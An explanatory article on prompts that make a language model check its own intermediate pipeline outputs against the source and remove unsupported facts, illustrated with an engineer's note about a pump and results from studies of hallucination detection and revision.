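# Self-correction prompts that remove unsupported facts from a language model's own intermediate outputs

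## What an unsupported fact in an intermediate output is

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Developers often split a long task into steps with separate prompts, so that the model first extracts facts from a document, then puts them in order, and then writes the report. At any step the model may write something that isn't in the document, which researchers usually call hallucination. One remedy is a self-correction prompt, which gives the model its earlier output and the document and asks it to keep only what the document supports.

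The task input is the text the model works from, such as a note, an article or a set of abstracts. A subtask output is what the model writes at one step and passes to the next. A claim is one statement in an output that a reader can check on its own.

### How a task becomes subtasks

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) divides a task between prompts and programs, using GPT-3. One prompt, the decomposer, writes a series of simpler questions. Each question goes to a handler, which may be another prompt with its own worked examples or an ordinary program such as a search engine. A controller program passes the answers between the decomposer and the handlers. To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the decomposer has one handler split the phrase into words, another pick out the first letter of each, and a third join the letters into "J R".

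A run of this kind leaves a record (f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ), where fᵢ is the handler, Qᵢ the question it received and Aᵢ its answer. The last answer, Aₖ, goes to the user, and the earlier answers are subtask outputs. The handler that picks out letters receives only the words that the splitting handler returned, not the original phrase. If that list had also contained "Smith", the result would have been "J R S", even with every later handler working correctly.

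An invented fact is harder to notice in an intermediate output than in a final answer, partly because a person reads the final answer, while the intermediate output goes into another prompt. Most hallucination benchmarks also score only the final output, as Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Final Answers*. When human reviewers checked 224 recorded runs of language-model agents on industrial maintenance tasks, including the intermediate steps, they found hallucinations in 153.

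The model at a later step may also lack the document it needs to check a fact. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-step financial pipeline in which only the first step read the company filings. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of planted wrong figures in the first step's output but 50.9% in the last step's. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), hallucinations inside reasoning steps are also harder to pinpoint than errors in short answers, and step-by-step reasoning can hide the cues that many detectors rely on.

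Looking for such facts requires an instruction that targets the intermediate text. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies an article, a question, and a model's reasoning and answer, and asks for one fact in the reasoning that the article does not support but that was central to the answer. The prompt requires the fact to be a full sentence with names instead of pronouns, so that it makes sense on its own.

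### The pump example

A short case is enough to show the distinctions that matter. The task input is an engineer's note:

> Maria Lopez, the site engineer, inspected the Elm Street pump on 3 March. She found a worn seal and ordered a replacement. The pump was switched off that afternoon.

The subtask is to list what is known about the pump, and a later step will use the list to write an account of why the pump was switched off. The model drafts six claims:

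1. Lopez inspected it on 3 March.
2. The seal was worn.
3. A replacement was ordered.
4. It was switched off that afternoon.
5. It was switched off because of the seal.
6. It was installed in 2009.

The note supports claims 1 to 4. Claim 5 is a plausible inference, because the note mentions the worn seal and the shutdown together but doesn't state a connection between them. Claim 6 is made up.

### Supported and true

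An unsupported fact is a claim that the task input neither states nor directly implies, even if the claim is true. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), a method for checking summaries of academic papers, likewise counts a claim as hallucinated if the provided source does not back it, even if other sources would. For example, if a source describes how a city carried out a transport policy and the summary adds that the policy was meant to address sustainability, the addition is a hallucination unless the source gives that as the goal.

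In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a claim by putting "According to the source" in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. "According to the note, the Elm Street pump was switched off on the afternoon of 3 March" passes, but "According to the note, the Elm Street pump was installed in 2009" fails, even if the town's records confirm that date. The claim has to make sense on its own, so "it" must first be replaced with "the Elm Street pump". Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether the claim is true.

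A fact can be true without support from the source, or false despite it. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not.

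If a prompt doesn't define "unsupported", different models may apply different standards. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had language models judge 900 final answers to factual questions, each beside a short reference answer. Human annotators had already accepted 499 of the answers as true. With a prompt that asked about support by the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 as hallucinated and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. With a prompt that asked about truth and told the judge not to treat absence as contradiction, they flagged 76 and 54. The flags were mistakes only because the judges were being tested on truth. Someone cleaning up a subtask output usually wants the stricter standard of support, and the gap between the two models is a good reason to state that standard explicitly in the prompt.

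"Follows directly" still leaves room for argument. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, try to fix the boundary with logic. Write D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for a sentence in the output, and let D ⊨ s mean that the document logically implies the sentence. Their main classes are then:

- Explicitly supported: D ⊨ s, and everything the sentence describes has an equivalent in the document.
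- Implicitly supported: D ⊨ s, but the document does not spell everything out.
- Out-dependent: the document alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- Fabricated: D and E together do not imply s, and D does not contradict it.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s, so the document implies that the sentence is false.

One article in their data reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters six times. This is correct, but a reader needs to know golf to confirm it from the article, so the sentence is out-dependent. Out-dependent sentences are unsupported facts under the definition above, and they are the ones a knowledgeable reader is most likely to accept. Among 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, which are final outputs, about 74% had support of one kind or the other, 15% were fabricated or contradicting, and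 9% were out-dependent. For GPT-5, the fabricated and contradicting share was 6%.

Claim 5, that the seal caused the shutdown, is harder to classify. The note does not imply it, even combined with a general knowledge of pumps, since Lopez might have shut the pump down for an unrelated reason. By the logic of Ding and colleagues, it is therefore fabricated, like the installation date. In *RAGTruth*, a collection of model answers, summaries and business descriptions with errors marked by hand, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate evident baseless information, such as a made-up date, from subtle baseless information, which extends the source with inferred details. They count both as hallucination, as well as details that may well be true but that the source leaves out.

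Inferences of this sort are common. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, studied summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. In one chat, two people argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 called him "their son", though nobody in the chat had said so. Such circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries, compared with 1% for BART, an older summarization model. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B are now old, so the 38% figure shows that this type of error exists but may not reflect how often it occurs today. The researchers think some of these inferences are reasonable in casual talk, but they note that the stakes change when a model adds a diagnosis of diabetes to a summary of a medical visit because blood sugar was discussed.

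Some checking prompts use a looser standard. One in *FaithLens* (2025) accepts a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't state, so a lenient judge could pass claim 5. That would be a serious mistake in the pump task, because the next step is to work out why the pump was switched off, and a list containing claim 5 would already include the answer as if it came from the note.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

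An unsupported fact can clash with the input or merely go beyond it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, sort hallucinations into eleven types, seven for faithfulness to the instruction, the input and the output's own logic, and four for errors about the world. Three of the eleven concern the relation between output and input:

| Type in the HAD taxonomy | What happens | In the pump example |
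|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with input content | The output conflicts with the input, and the input alone is enough to refute it | "Lopez inspected it on 5 March" |
| Baseless information | The output adds something that the input neither contains nor rules out | "It was installed in 2009" |
| Information omission | The output leaves out something that the task required it to keep | The list no longer mentions the shutdown |

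The difference affects how a checker finds the error. The checker can compare the wrong inspection date with a sentence in the note. The note doesn't mention an installation date, so the checker must read all of it to establish that the date is unsupported. At least one automated method, however, finds additions more easily than conflicts. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's internal representations of the output with those of the input. On answers and summaries from RAGTruth, it found 75.8% of evident and 82.9% of subtle baseless material, but only 15.8% of evident and 18.3% of subtle conflicts. Its developers suspect that baseless material stands out because nothing in the input resembles it, whereas a wrong date looks much like the right one.

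### Good and bad corrections

A correction prompt is an instruction to the model to revise its own earlier output. In some designs, the model first writes a critique, which describes what is wrong, and then revises the output. A task-specific correction names the task, the kind of output and the errors to look for: "This is a list of facts from an engineer's note; remove any cause, date or history that the note does not give." A task-agnostic correction can be used unchanged in any pipeline: "Remove anything that the input does not support."

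Three revisions of the pump list show what can happen next:

| Claim in the draft | Good correction | Over-deletion | Persistent fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lopez inspected it on 3 March | kept | kept | kept |
| 2. The seal was worn | kept | kept | kept |
| 3. A replacement was ordered | kept | kept | kept |
| 4. It was switched off that afternoon | kept | lost | kept |
| 5. It was switched off because of the seal | removed | removed | removed |
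| 6. It was installed in 2009 | removed | removed | becomes "the pump was old" |

Over-deletion is the removal of supported claims along with, or instead of, unsupported ones. Claims 4 and 5 share most of their words, so a model that deletes the cause can easily delete the event too. The remaining claims are correct, but the next step has to explain a shutdown that the list no longer mentions.

A persistent fabrication is an unsupported fact that survives correction, unchanged or reworded. For example, if a correction replaces an invented year with "The pump was old", a check that searches for the year would wrongly pass the output. The vaguer wording may even do more damage, because age sounds like a reason to switch a pump off.

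Two rates describe how well a check finds errors. The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. If the model flags claims 4, 5 and 6, its detection rate is two out of two and its false alarm rate is one out of four. Neither rate measures how well the model rewrites the claims it flags. A model can correctly flag the installation date and still change it to "the pump was old".

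### Input, memory and web search

All of this assumes that facts are checked against the input and that the model has access to it. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that any judgment of hallucination depends on what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A summary is judged only against its source document. The answer to a factual question with no document is judged against the world, but the model has only its memory to draw on. When a search supplies text, the usual policy is that the text overrides memory.

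Memory is a weak standard for checking the pump list. The model's training data probably didn't include the Elm Street pump, so the model can judge only whether 2009 sounds plausible, which it does. The false figures that Singh and Pawar planted also sounded plausible. In the first step's output, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them without access to the filings, while a simple number-matching program flagged 91.9%. The program had the reference figures and the text from before the errors were added, so its score is closer to an upper limit than to what a correction prompt would achieve.

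Xu and colleagues found a similar divide with errors planted in the finished outputs of many tasks. They scored their detector by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were right. The detector scored 84.80 on baseless information and 71.43 on contradictions of the input, but 35.90 on errors in recalling single facts about the world and 26.87 on errors that linked several such facts. Adding retrieved Wikipedia text raised the score for linked facts to 52.17, but the score for single facts only to 37.84.

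A web search can also show that a claim is true without showing that the note supports it. If the search found a council record showing that the pump was installed in 2009, claim 6 would be true, and a correction that checks for truth would keep it, but one that checks against the note would still remove it.

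## The parts of a correction prompt

Published correction prompts differ widely, but most of what they contain falls under seven headings.

| Part | Example for the pump list |
|---|---|
| Task input | The engineer's note, in full |
| Draft | The six claims, numbered |
| Standard of support | "Keep a claim only if the note states it or directly implies it" |
| Permitted actions | "Delete a claim that fails, or cut it down to the part that the note supports" |
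| Preservation instruction | "Copy every other claim word for word" |
| Permission to find nothing wrong | "If the note supports every claim, answer 'No changes'" |
| Output format | "Return the numbered list and nothing else" |

### The input and the draft

Without the note in the prompt, the model has to check the list from memory. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RE-EX*, measured how much evidence helps. They used 157 long answers by GPT-3.5, in which human annotators had marked each fact as true or false. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then revised the answers with and without search results in the prompt. GPT-4 corrected 24.5% of the false facts without search results and 45.2% with them, while GPT-3.5 corrected 8.4% and 25.4%. The experiment checked final answers against the web, so it tested whether facts were true rather than whether a task input supported them.

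The original instructions can matter as much as the source text. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a project plan for a sensor-data system in two steps, first listing the requirements as facts and then writing the plan from that list. GPT-5 also compared each plan with one written in a single call. Over 100 runs of the same task, it rated the two-step plan better in 34, equal in 25 and worse in 41. The worse plans tended to lack monitoring, documentation or security work, and Freeman and colleagues concluded that the list of facts had left out these requirements. When they added the original request to the second step as a checklist, GPT-5 rated eight out of ten two-step plans better.

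The paper's explanation is plausible but uncertain. According to its appendix, the second step of the first version already contained the original request, so the two versions may have differed mainly in the checklist wording. Ten runs are also very few. The list of facts was a real subtask output, but the judge scored only the final plan.

How the draft appears in the prompt may matter too. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output but catch the same kind of error in outside text. On two sets of maths problems, models produced 179.5% and 73.6% more correction markers (words such as "But" and "However" that signal a change of course) when the errors came from outside. This favours pasting the labelled draft into a fresh request over asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. For lists of facts, this is a reasonable guess rather than a measured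 result.

### The standard and the permitted actions

The criterion in the RE-EX prompts is "factual accuracy", so a true but unsupported claim can pass. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard to check summaries of long documents. Its system turns the summary's claims into questions, and a model must answer each one using only what the source explicitly states, or return "UNANSWERABLE" if the source lacks the information. The note doesn't answer the question "Why was the pump switched off?", so claim 5 would fail.

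Taken literally, a ban on unstated facts would also exclude facts that the source directly implies. For example, the note implies that the seal was worn on 3 March, though no sentence in it states this. A prompt therefore needs to specify that direct implications are allowed, and it helps to name the kind of inference that isn't, such as guessing a cause from two neighbouring events.

The prompt also needs to specify what the model may do with a claim that fails. Replacement works when the input supplies the correct detail, as it does for "Lopez inspected it on 5 March". If the model could only keep or delete that claim, removing the wrong detail would also remove the inspection. But an invented fact often has no correct counterpart. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) includes a prompt that collects corrections in the form "old factor -> new factor". For claim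 6, the model would have nothing to write after the arrow, and without a delete option it may make something up.

A replacement can be supported by evidence and still not correct the original error. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021) gives the example of the false claim that France is in South America. Evidence might support "France is a republic", but a reader wants "France is in Europe". Kim and colleagues show an odder case, in which an older method left a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty stating that "He was not born on December 18, 1949". Their scoring counts a denial like this, or a deletion, as a corrected fact.

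Weakening a claim is the riskiest of the three actions, because the weaker claim may still be unsupported. A model can cut "It was switched off because of the seal" to "It was switched off", since the note supports what remains. But changing "installed in 2009" to "old" keeps the fabrication in a vaguer form.

### Leaving the rest unchanged

A model that rewrites a list may change claims it wasn't asked to change. The clearest test of an instruction against this comes from computer code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each, and measured how far a model's edits went beyond it. An instruction to preserve the existing code cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on their scale, and raised the share of repaired programs that worked by 2.3 percentage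 points.

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, went further and restricted what the model could see. Their method has a model break a summary into triples, such as "Elm Street pump / installed in / 2009". A separate classifier flags any triple that the source does not support, and two prompts then deal with each flagged triple:

1. The model receives the source and the triple, and returns a corrected triple.
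2. The model receives the summary, the old triple and the new one, and swaps the information without making any other change.

The model never has the source and the whole summary in front of it together, which limits its chances to add or drop other details. For comparison, Sansford and colleagues also used a single direct prompt with both texts. It told the model, Claude 2, to make minimal changes and to keep as much as possible exactly the same. They measured similarity to the original summary with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words. These are the results with one of their three classifiers, TrueTeacher:

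| Set of summaries | Errors corrected, direct prompt | Errors corrected, triple by triple | Similarity, direct prompt | Similarity, triple by triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 53.1% | 59.8% | 0.781 | 0.884 |
| QAGS-C | 47.1% | 59.6% | 0.809 | 0.889 |
| QAGS-X | 71.1% | 69.3% | 0.643 | 0.797 |

The triple method corrected more errors in seven of nine comparisons across the three classifiers, and stayed closer to the original in all nine. Both exceptions were on QAGS-X, where summaries average only 18 words. The correction figures should be read with some caution because the same classifier was used to find the errors and to check whether they were gone. Sansford and colleagues therefore call them "believed" corrections. The similarity figures don't have this problem, but a high score could also mean that an error is still there.

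The triple method is weak at removing invented facts. Its first prompt requires three non-empty entries and doesn't let the model delete a triple, so the model would have to replace claim 6 with some other statement about the pump.

The output format can protect unchanged text more reliably than an instruction can. If the model returns only a list of edits, a program can apply them and copy everything else from the draft. This may be more useful with recent models, because their mistakes are harder to spot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a 2026 study of repeated document editing, found that deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The newer models' damage was mostly altered or distorted content, which readers can't detect by looking for missing lines.

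In a pipeline, the output format should also exclude commentary, because a remark such as "I removed the unsupported installation date of 2009" would put the invented date into the next prompt.

### Direct revision or critique first

The critique and the revision can take one model call or two, and RE-EX has a version of each. In the one-step version, a single prompt contains the answer and the search results, and the model both explains the errors and revises the answer. In the two-step version, the first prompt produces only the explanations. The second contains the answer and those explanations but not the search results, so the revision depends on the accuracy of the explanations. In both versions, the model can answer "None" if it finds no errors.

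Kim and colleagues report two scores. Correction accuracy is the share of false facts that the revision fixed or removed. Revision accuracy is the share of all facts that were either true and kept or false and corrected.

| Method, with search results | Correction accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Correction accuracy, GPT-4 | Revision accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Revision accuracy, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without explanation | 25.4% | 45.2% | 67.5% | 74.7% |
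| RE-EX, one step | 42.8% | 46.6% | 70.3% | 75.4% |
| RE-EX, two steps | 52.2% | 50.2% | 71.5% | 74.9% |

Explaining first made a large difference for GPT-3.5 and a small one for GPT-4. For GPT-4, the two-step version corrected more false facts than the one-step version but had a slightly lower revision accuracy. If both scores pool all 4,886 facts in the data, GPT-4 kept about 91% of the true facts with the one-step version and about 88% with the two-step version.

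The option to answer "None" depends on the model's ability to tell answers with errors from answers without any, which Kim and colleagues also tested. On 50 general answers, GPT-4 scored 87.0% in two steps and 84.2% in one. On 358 claims from the WiCE dataset, it scored 55.8% in two steps and 50.7% in one, where guessing would give 50%.

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on summaries, with the source document in the prompt. In one test set of 267 short summaries, 56.6% were already consistent with their sources. GPT-4 left 66% of the summaries unchanged when it revised them directly, but only 8% when it first wrote feedback on each sentence. With feedback, it must therefore have edited most of the consistent summaries, even though the feedback prompt allowed "no error" as an answer.

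The feedback helped with real errors. A GPT-4 judge rated the revised summary more consistent than the original in 25% of cases with feedback and 13% without, and less consistent in at most 1%. But the judge scored only consistency, so it would not have penalized a revision for dropping a supported detail. When a separate checking model, MiniCheck, first flagged the suspect sentences, GPT-4 left 51% of the summaries unchanged and still improved 21%. Direct revision can also change too little. In a second set, where only 24.2% of the summaries were consistent, it left 87% unchanged.

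The content of the critique also matters. With Llama 3 as the reviser, critiques that only pointed to the faulty words raised the average consistency score by 0.19 on a five-point scale, while critiques that also gave a reason and a suggested fix raised it by 0.39. The reviser usually follows the critique. In 50 revisions that Wadhwa and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-4 carried out an average of 92% of the feedback points. A mistaken criticism is therefore likely to damage the text.

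### Prompts that demand faults

Mistaken criticisms are common. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction by five models made 342 final answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported an error that didn't exist.

A prompt can try to discourage this. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) told the critic not to assume the answer was right or wrong, to flag only specific errors, and otherwise to reply "No errors found." On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed 13.25% of its answers from right to wrong and 12.75% from wrong to right. Stav and colleagues did not test the prompt without these instructions, so their results don't show how much the instructions helped. On logic problems where the model could check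 every condition, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. In a word game, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues and scored slightly lower afterwards.

In their critique-and-refine condition, Freeman and colleagues had GPT-5 draft the project plan, name "exactly 3 potential inaccuracies, vague statements, or missed requirements", and rewrite the plan to fix all three. They set the number so that the model could not return an empty critique. GPT-5, again acting as judge, preferred the rewritten plan in all ten runs. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the three flaws may have been matters of style, and that a model judging its own work may favour its own style. The task had no source document, so the result does not show whether the prompt removes unsupported facts.

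Requiring a fixed number of faults suits a project plan better than a list of facts, because a plan can nearly always be improved. The pump list has two unsupported claims and four supported ones, so a model that must name three faults has to criticize something the note supports, and the next prompt then has it fix that too. Given the same prompt after a good correction, the model would still have to name three more faults. The "very harsh" feedback prompt in *Factored Verification* raises a similar concern.

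Some prompts tell the model that its output contains errors without saying how many. Nguyen and colleagues' revision prompt says that the summary contains facts that do not match the source, and tells the model to change only what is needed to make it consistent. On scientific papers, the average consistency score of summaries that had scored low rose from 0.538 to 0.691 on a scale of 0 to 1. Across all the summaries, the average fell from 0.778 to 0.732, though some of these revisions aimed to add missing content. The gain for low-scoring summaries is probably overstated, because low scores tend to rise somewhat when measured again. Even so, a prompt that assumes errors makes most sense after a separate check has found some.

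Forceful wording is not always harmful. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes one of the few tests inside a chain of steps, using 685 intermediate steps from school maths problems. A detector flagged suspect steps, and the model then received a message ranging from "that step looks wrong" to "that's definitely wrong". The model left nearly all the correct steps unchanged but fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong ones. Arithmetic may be a special case, because the model can redo a sum and get the same answer.

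A model that is allowed to report no errors can miss real ones. Wadhwa and colleagues trained small Llama models as critics on an even mix of good and bad sentences. When these critics had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, they answered "no error" for 99% of the sentences in which people had found one. GPT-4, which had the same option but no special training, did so for 18%.

### Two prompts for the pump list

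The two prompts below are illustrations, not experimental results. The first comes with the six claims but without the note:

> This list of facts about a pump contains errors. Find three problems with it, then write an improved version.

The second comes with both:

> Below are an engineer's note and a numbered draft list of claims. A later step will use the list to explain why the pump was switched off. Check each claim against the note alone. A claim is supported if the note states it or if it must be true given the note. Do not infer that one event caused another merely because the note mentions them together. Write one line for each claim. Write KEEP if the note supports all of it. Write CUT, followed by the supported part, if the note supports only some of it. Write DELETE if the note supports none of it, or if another claim already covers the supported part. Do not replace an unsupported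 detail with a vaguer one. Any number of claims may be unsupported, including none. Write only these lines.

| Claim | What the weak prompt invites | What the strong prompt invites |
|---|---|---|
| 4. It was switched off that afternoon | The model needs a third problem, and "that afternoon" looks vague, so it may reword or drop the claim | KEEP, because the note contains the same statement |
| 5. It was switched off because of the seal | The claim fits claims 2 and 4, so the model may keep it or even add detail about the damage | DELETE, because the note gives no cause and claim 4 already covers the shutdown |
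| 6. It was installed in 2009 | The model cannot check the year, so it may keep it, choose another or write "the pump was old" | DELETE, because the note gives neither a date nor an age |

With the strong prompt, a program can copy every KEEP claim from the draft, so the model can't reword claim 4 while handling claim 5. But the model may still mark claim 4 DELETE by mistake, or keep claim 5 on the basis of a worn seal.

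## Correction prompts written for one task and prompts written for any task

The longer pump prompt fits only one step of one pipeline because it names the texts involved and warns against one mistake. A developer with a twenty-step pipeline must either write twenty such prompts or find one wording that suits every step.

### The case for each

The main argument for task-specific wording is that content that would be an error at one step may be required at another. A step that lists the facts in the engineer's note shouldn't add a cause for the shutdown, but a step that proposes possible causes has to. A general prompt such as "Remove anything that the input does not support" would leave the second step with almost no output. Specific wording can also tell the model to check for mistakes that are common at a given step, such as invented dates in a timeline. However, task-specific prompts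 take more work to write, and one that mentions only causes and dates may lead the model to overlook an invented name.

A developer can run a task-agnostic prompt after every step without designing a new one for each subtask. Some pipelines require this kind of prompt. The decomposer in Khot and colleagues' system writes its questions while the program is running, so a developer can't prepare a separate correction prompt for each question.

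None of the studies discussed here compares task-specific prompts with general ones on subtask outputs. The closest evidence comes from summaries, final answers and puzzles, where researchers added a task description to a general procedure or had the model write one.

### One sentence about the task

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, combine the two approaches. Their method uses the same four prompts for every task, plus a short description, the routing sentence, that changes with the task. For summaries, the routing sentence tells the model that it has a document and a summary, and that it must decide whether the summary contains hallucinated content. It doesn't list the errors to look for, so it is much less specific than the pump prompt. The four steps are:

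1. Plan: the model receives the text and the routing sentence, and writes a plan for checking the text.
2. Reason: it carries out the plan step by step and writes down its reasoning.
3. Judge: it uses that reasoning to answer yes or no to whether the text contains hallucinated content.
4. Revise: if the answer is yes, it receives the text and the reasoning again and writes a version without hallucinations.

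The planning prompt is the same for every task, but the plan differs, so the model writes part of the task-specific wording. The revision prompt is minimal, with no definition of support and no instruction to leave the rest of the text unchanged.

Zhao and Zhang tested the method on five tasks with 300 or 400 texts each, half of them containing a hallucination. The texts came from existing benchmarks, so the model was checking finished material rather than its own drafts. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they started with a direct question to GPT-3.5, added the routing sentence, and then added the planning and reasoning steps. These are the F1 scores for detection:

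| Task | Direct question | With routing sentence | With routing sentence and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 24.7 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Pairs of texts that may contradict each other | 46.0 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 62.8 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| Answers to questions | 33.5 | 39.3 | 67.8 |
| Maths problems that may be unanswerable | 50.9 | 50.3 | 80.3 |

The routing sentence accounted for 35.3 of the 41.2 points gained on summaries, 5.8 of the 34.3 gained on answers to questions, and none of the 29.4 gained on maths problems.

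A likely reason is that the routing sentence helps most when the model only has to compare two texts in the prompt, as it does when checking a summary or looking for a contradiction. In the question-answering test, the model had the question and the answer but no source passage, so it had to rely on memory, and naming the task could not supply the missing facts. To tell whether a maths problem is unanswerable, the model has to work through it. Checking a list of facts against a note is most like checking a summary, which suggests that a sentence naming the note and the list would be worth including.

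Zhao and Zhang never tested the reasoning steps without the routing sentence, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with no task description. For comparison, they ran two general reasoning prompts from earlier research, which scored 22.1 and 6.7 on summaries, both below the direct question. Those prompts also differ from HalluClean in other ways, so their scores are only weak evidence that general reasoning is not enough.

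F1 also hides a cost. Since half of the texts contain a hallucination, F1 and accuracy together determine the detection rate and the false alarm rate, here counted per text instead of per claim. With F1 and accuracy A written as fractions, the detection rate is r = F1(1 − A)/(1 − F1) and the false alarm rate is f = 1 + r − 2A. The results for three of the tasks are:

| Task | Direct question: detected / false alarms | With routing sentence: detected / false alarms | Full method: detected / false alarms |
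|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 14.5% / 3% | 52% / 22% | 59.5% / 21% |
| Answers to questions | 20.5% / 2% | 26.5% / 8.5% | 70.5% / 37.5% |
| Maths problems | 42% / 23% | 41% / 22% | 75.5% / 12.5% |

The routing sentence worked on summaries partly by making GPT-3.5 more likely to flag any text. The model caught far more bad summaries, but it also flagged about one in five good ones, and each false alarm sends a faithful text to the revision prompt. Adding the reasoning steps helped it catch a few more bad summaries without causing more false alarms.

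On answers to questions, the reasoning steps raised the false alarm rate to 37.5%. Zhao and Zhang then gave the model background text. By the same calculation, the full method now detected 73% of the hallucinated answers, about as many as before, and falsely flagged 8.5% of the correct ones. The background text therefore mainly kept GPT-3.5 from flagging correct answers as hallucinated.

Stronger models gained less. With DeepSeek-V3, the full method raised F1 on summaries from 55.0 to 62.9, but accuracy only from 66.5% to 67.5%, because false alarms rose along with detections. No breakdown by component exists for a model newer than GPT-3.5, and the routing sentence may help a current model less.

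A pipeline can apply this idea by using one general correction prompt with a blank for the task. In the pump example, the blank at the first step might contain "The input is an engineer's note and the output is a list of facts taken from it." At the next step, it might contain "The input is that list and the output is an account of why the pump was switched off." It would also be reasonable to add the likely errors to the prompt, but HalluClean doesn't test this.

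### Two scores for the same revision

Zhao and Zhang score the revised texts in two ways, and the scores are far apart on answers to questions. With GPT-3.5, the hallucination reduction rate was 72.5% and the revision success rate was 25.5%.

For the reduction rate, GPT-4o-mini checks the revised texts for hallucinations, and the score compares the number before and after revision. A revision can score well on this measure by saying very little. The revision success rate uses BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and counts a revision as a success if its similarity to a reference answer is above 0.85. An answer that contains nothing false but names the wrong person, or nobody, would do well on the reduction rate but probably not count as a success. A correct answer in unusual wording could also fall below the threshold.

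The exact gap is uncertain because an appendix table gives a revision success rate of 69.0% for what appears to be the same setup. The reduction rate is also less informative about revision than its name suggests. It equals the detection rate to within rounding in four of the five tasks and is about two points higher in question answering, so practically every text the method flagged counted as repaired.

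In one of the paper's examples of such a repair, a person talking about basketball asks the assistant whether there is a sport it likes better. The assistant replies that the Brooklyn Nets are a soccer team, that they were runners-up in the 2003 World Cup, and that it prefers American football. The revision removes the false statements, but it also removes the preference for American football, which was the answer to the question. It replaces that answer with lines copied from earlier in the conversation, including the person's question. Zhao and Zhang present this revision as a success, which it is when measured by the reduction rate.

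For summaries, the two scores were almost the same, 59.5% and 59.0%, possibly because the measure misses small errors. A long summary with one wrong name is already close in meaning to the reference, so it might pass the 0.85 threshold without any correction.

In a second example, the question is which Dutch DJ produced a certain song. The original answer doesn't name anyone, and the revised answer is "Afrojack." This is correct, but the model supplied the name from memory. If the subtask were to list facts from a document, the same kind of revision would add an unsupported fact.

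### Task descriptions that the model writes

If a short description helps, the model could write a longer one at every step, and the developer would need only one prompt. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test this in *Beyond Output Critique* with a method called Self-Thought. The model gives a first answer, then follows a general prompt to describe the task without solving it. The description covers the key information, the restrictions on a valid answer, a more general version of the problem, a version written as a Python program, and the expected answer format. The model then solves the task again using this description.

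Wan and colleagues used two sets of competition maths problems and three kinds of puzzle: making 24 from four numbers, sorting words, and finding a checkmate in one move. They compared Self-Thought with Self-Refine, in which the model comments on its answer and then revises it, and with a method in which the model writes a yes-or-no checklist for the task and fixes whatever fails. Average accuracy after one round was:

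| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Own checklist | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 32% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 49% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 45% | 72% |

Self-Thought also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones in some tasks. In the Game of 24, Self-Refine turned 24.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers from right to wrong, while Self-Thought did so for 2.0%.

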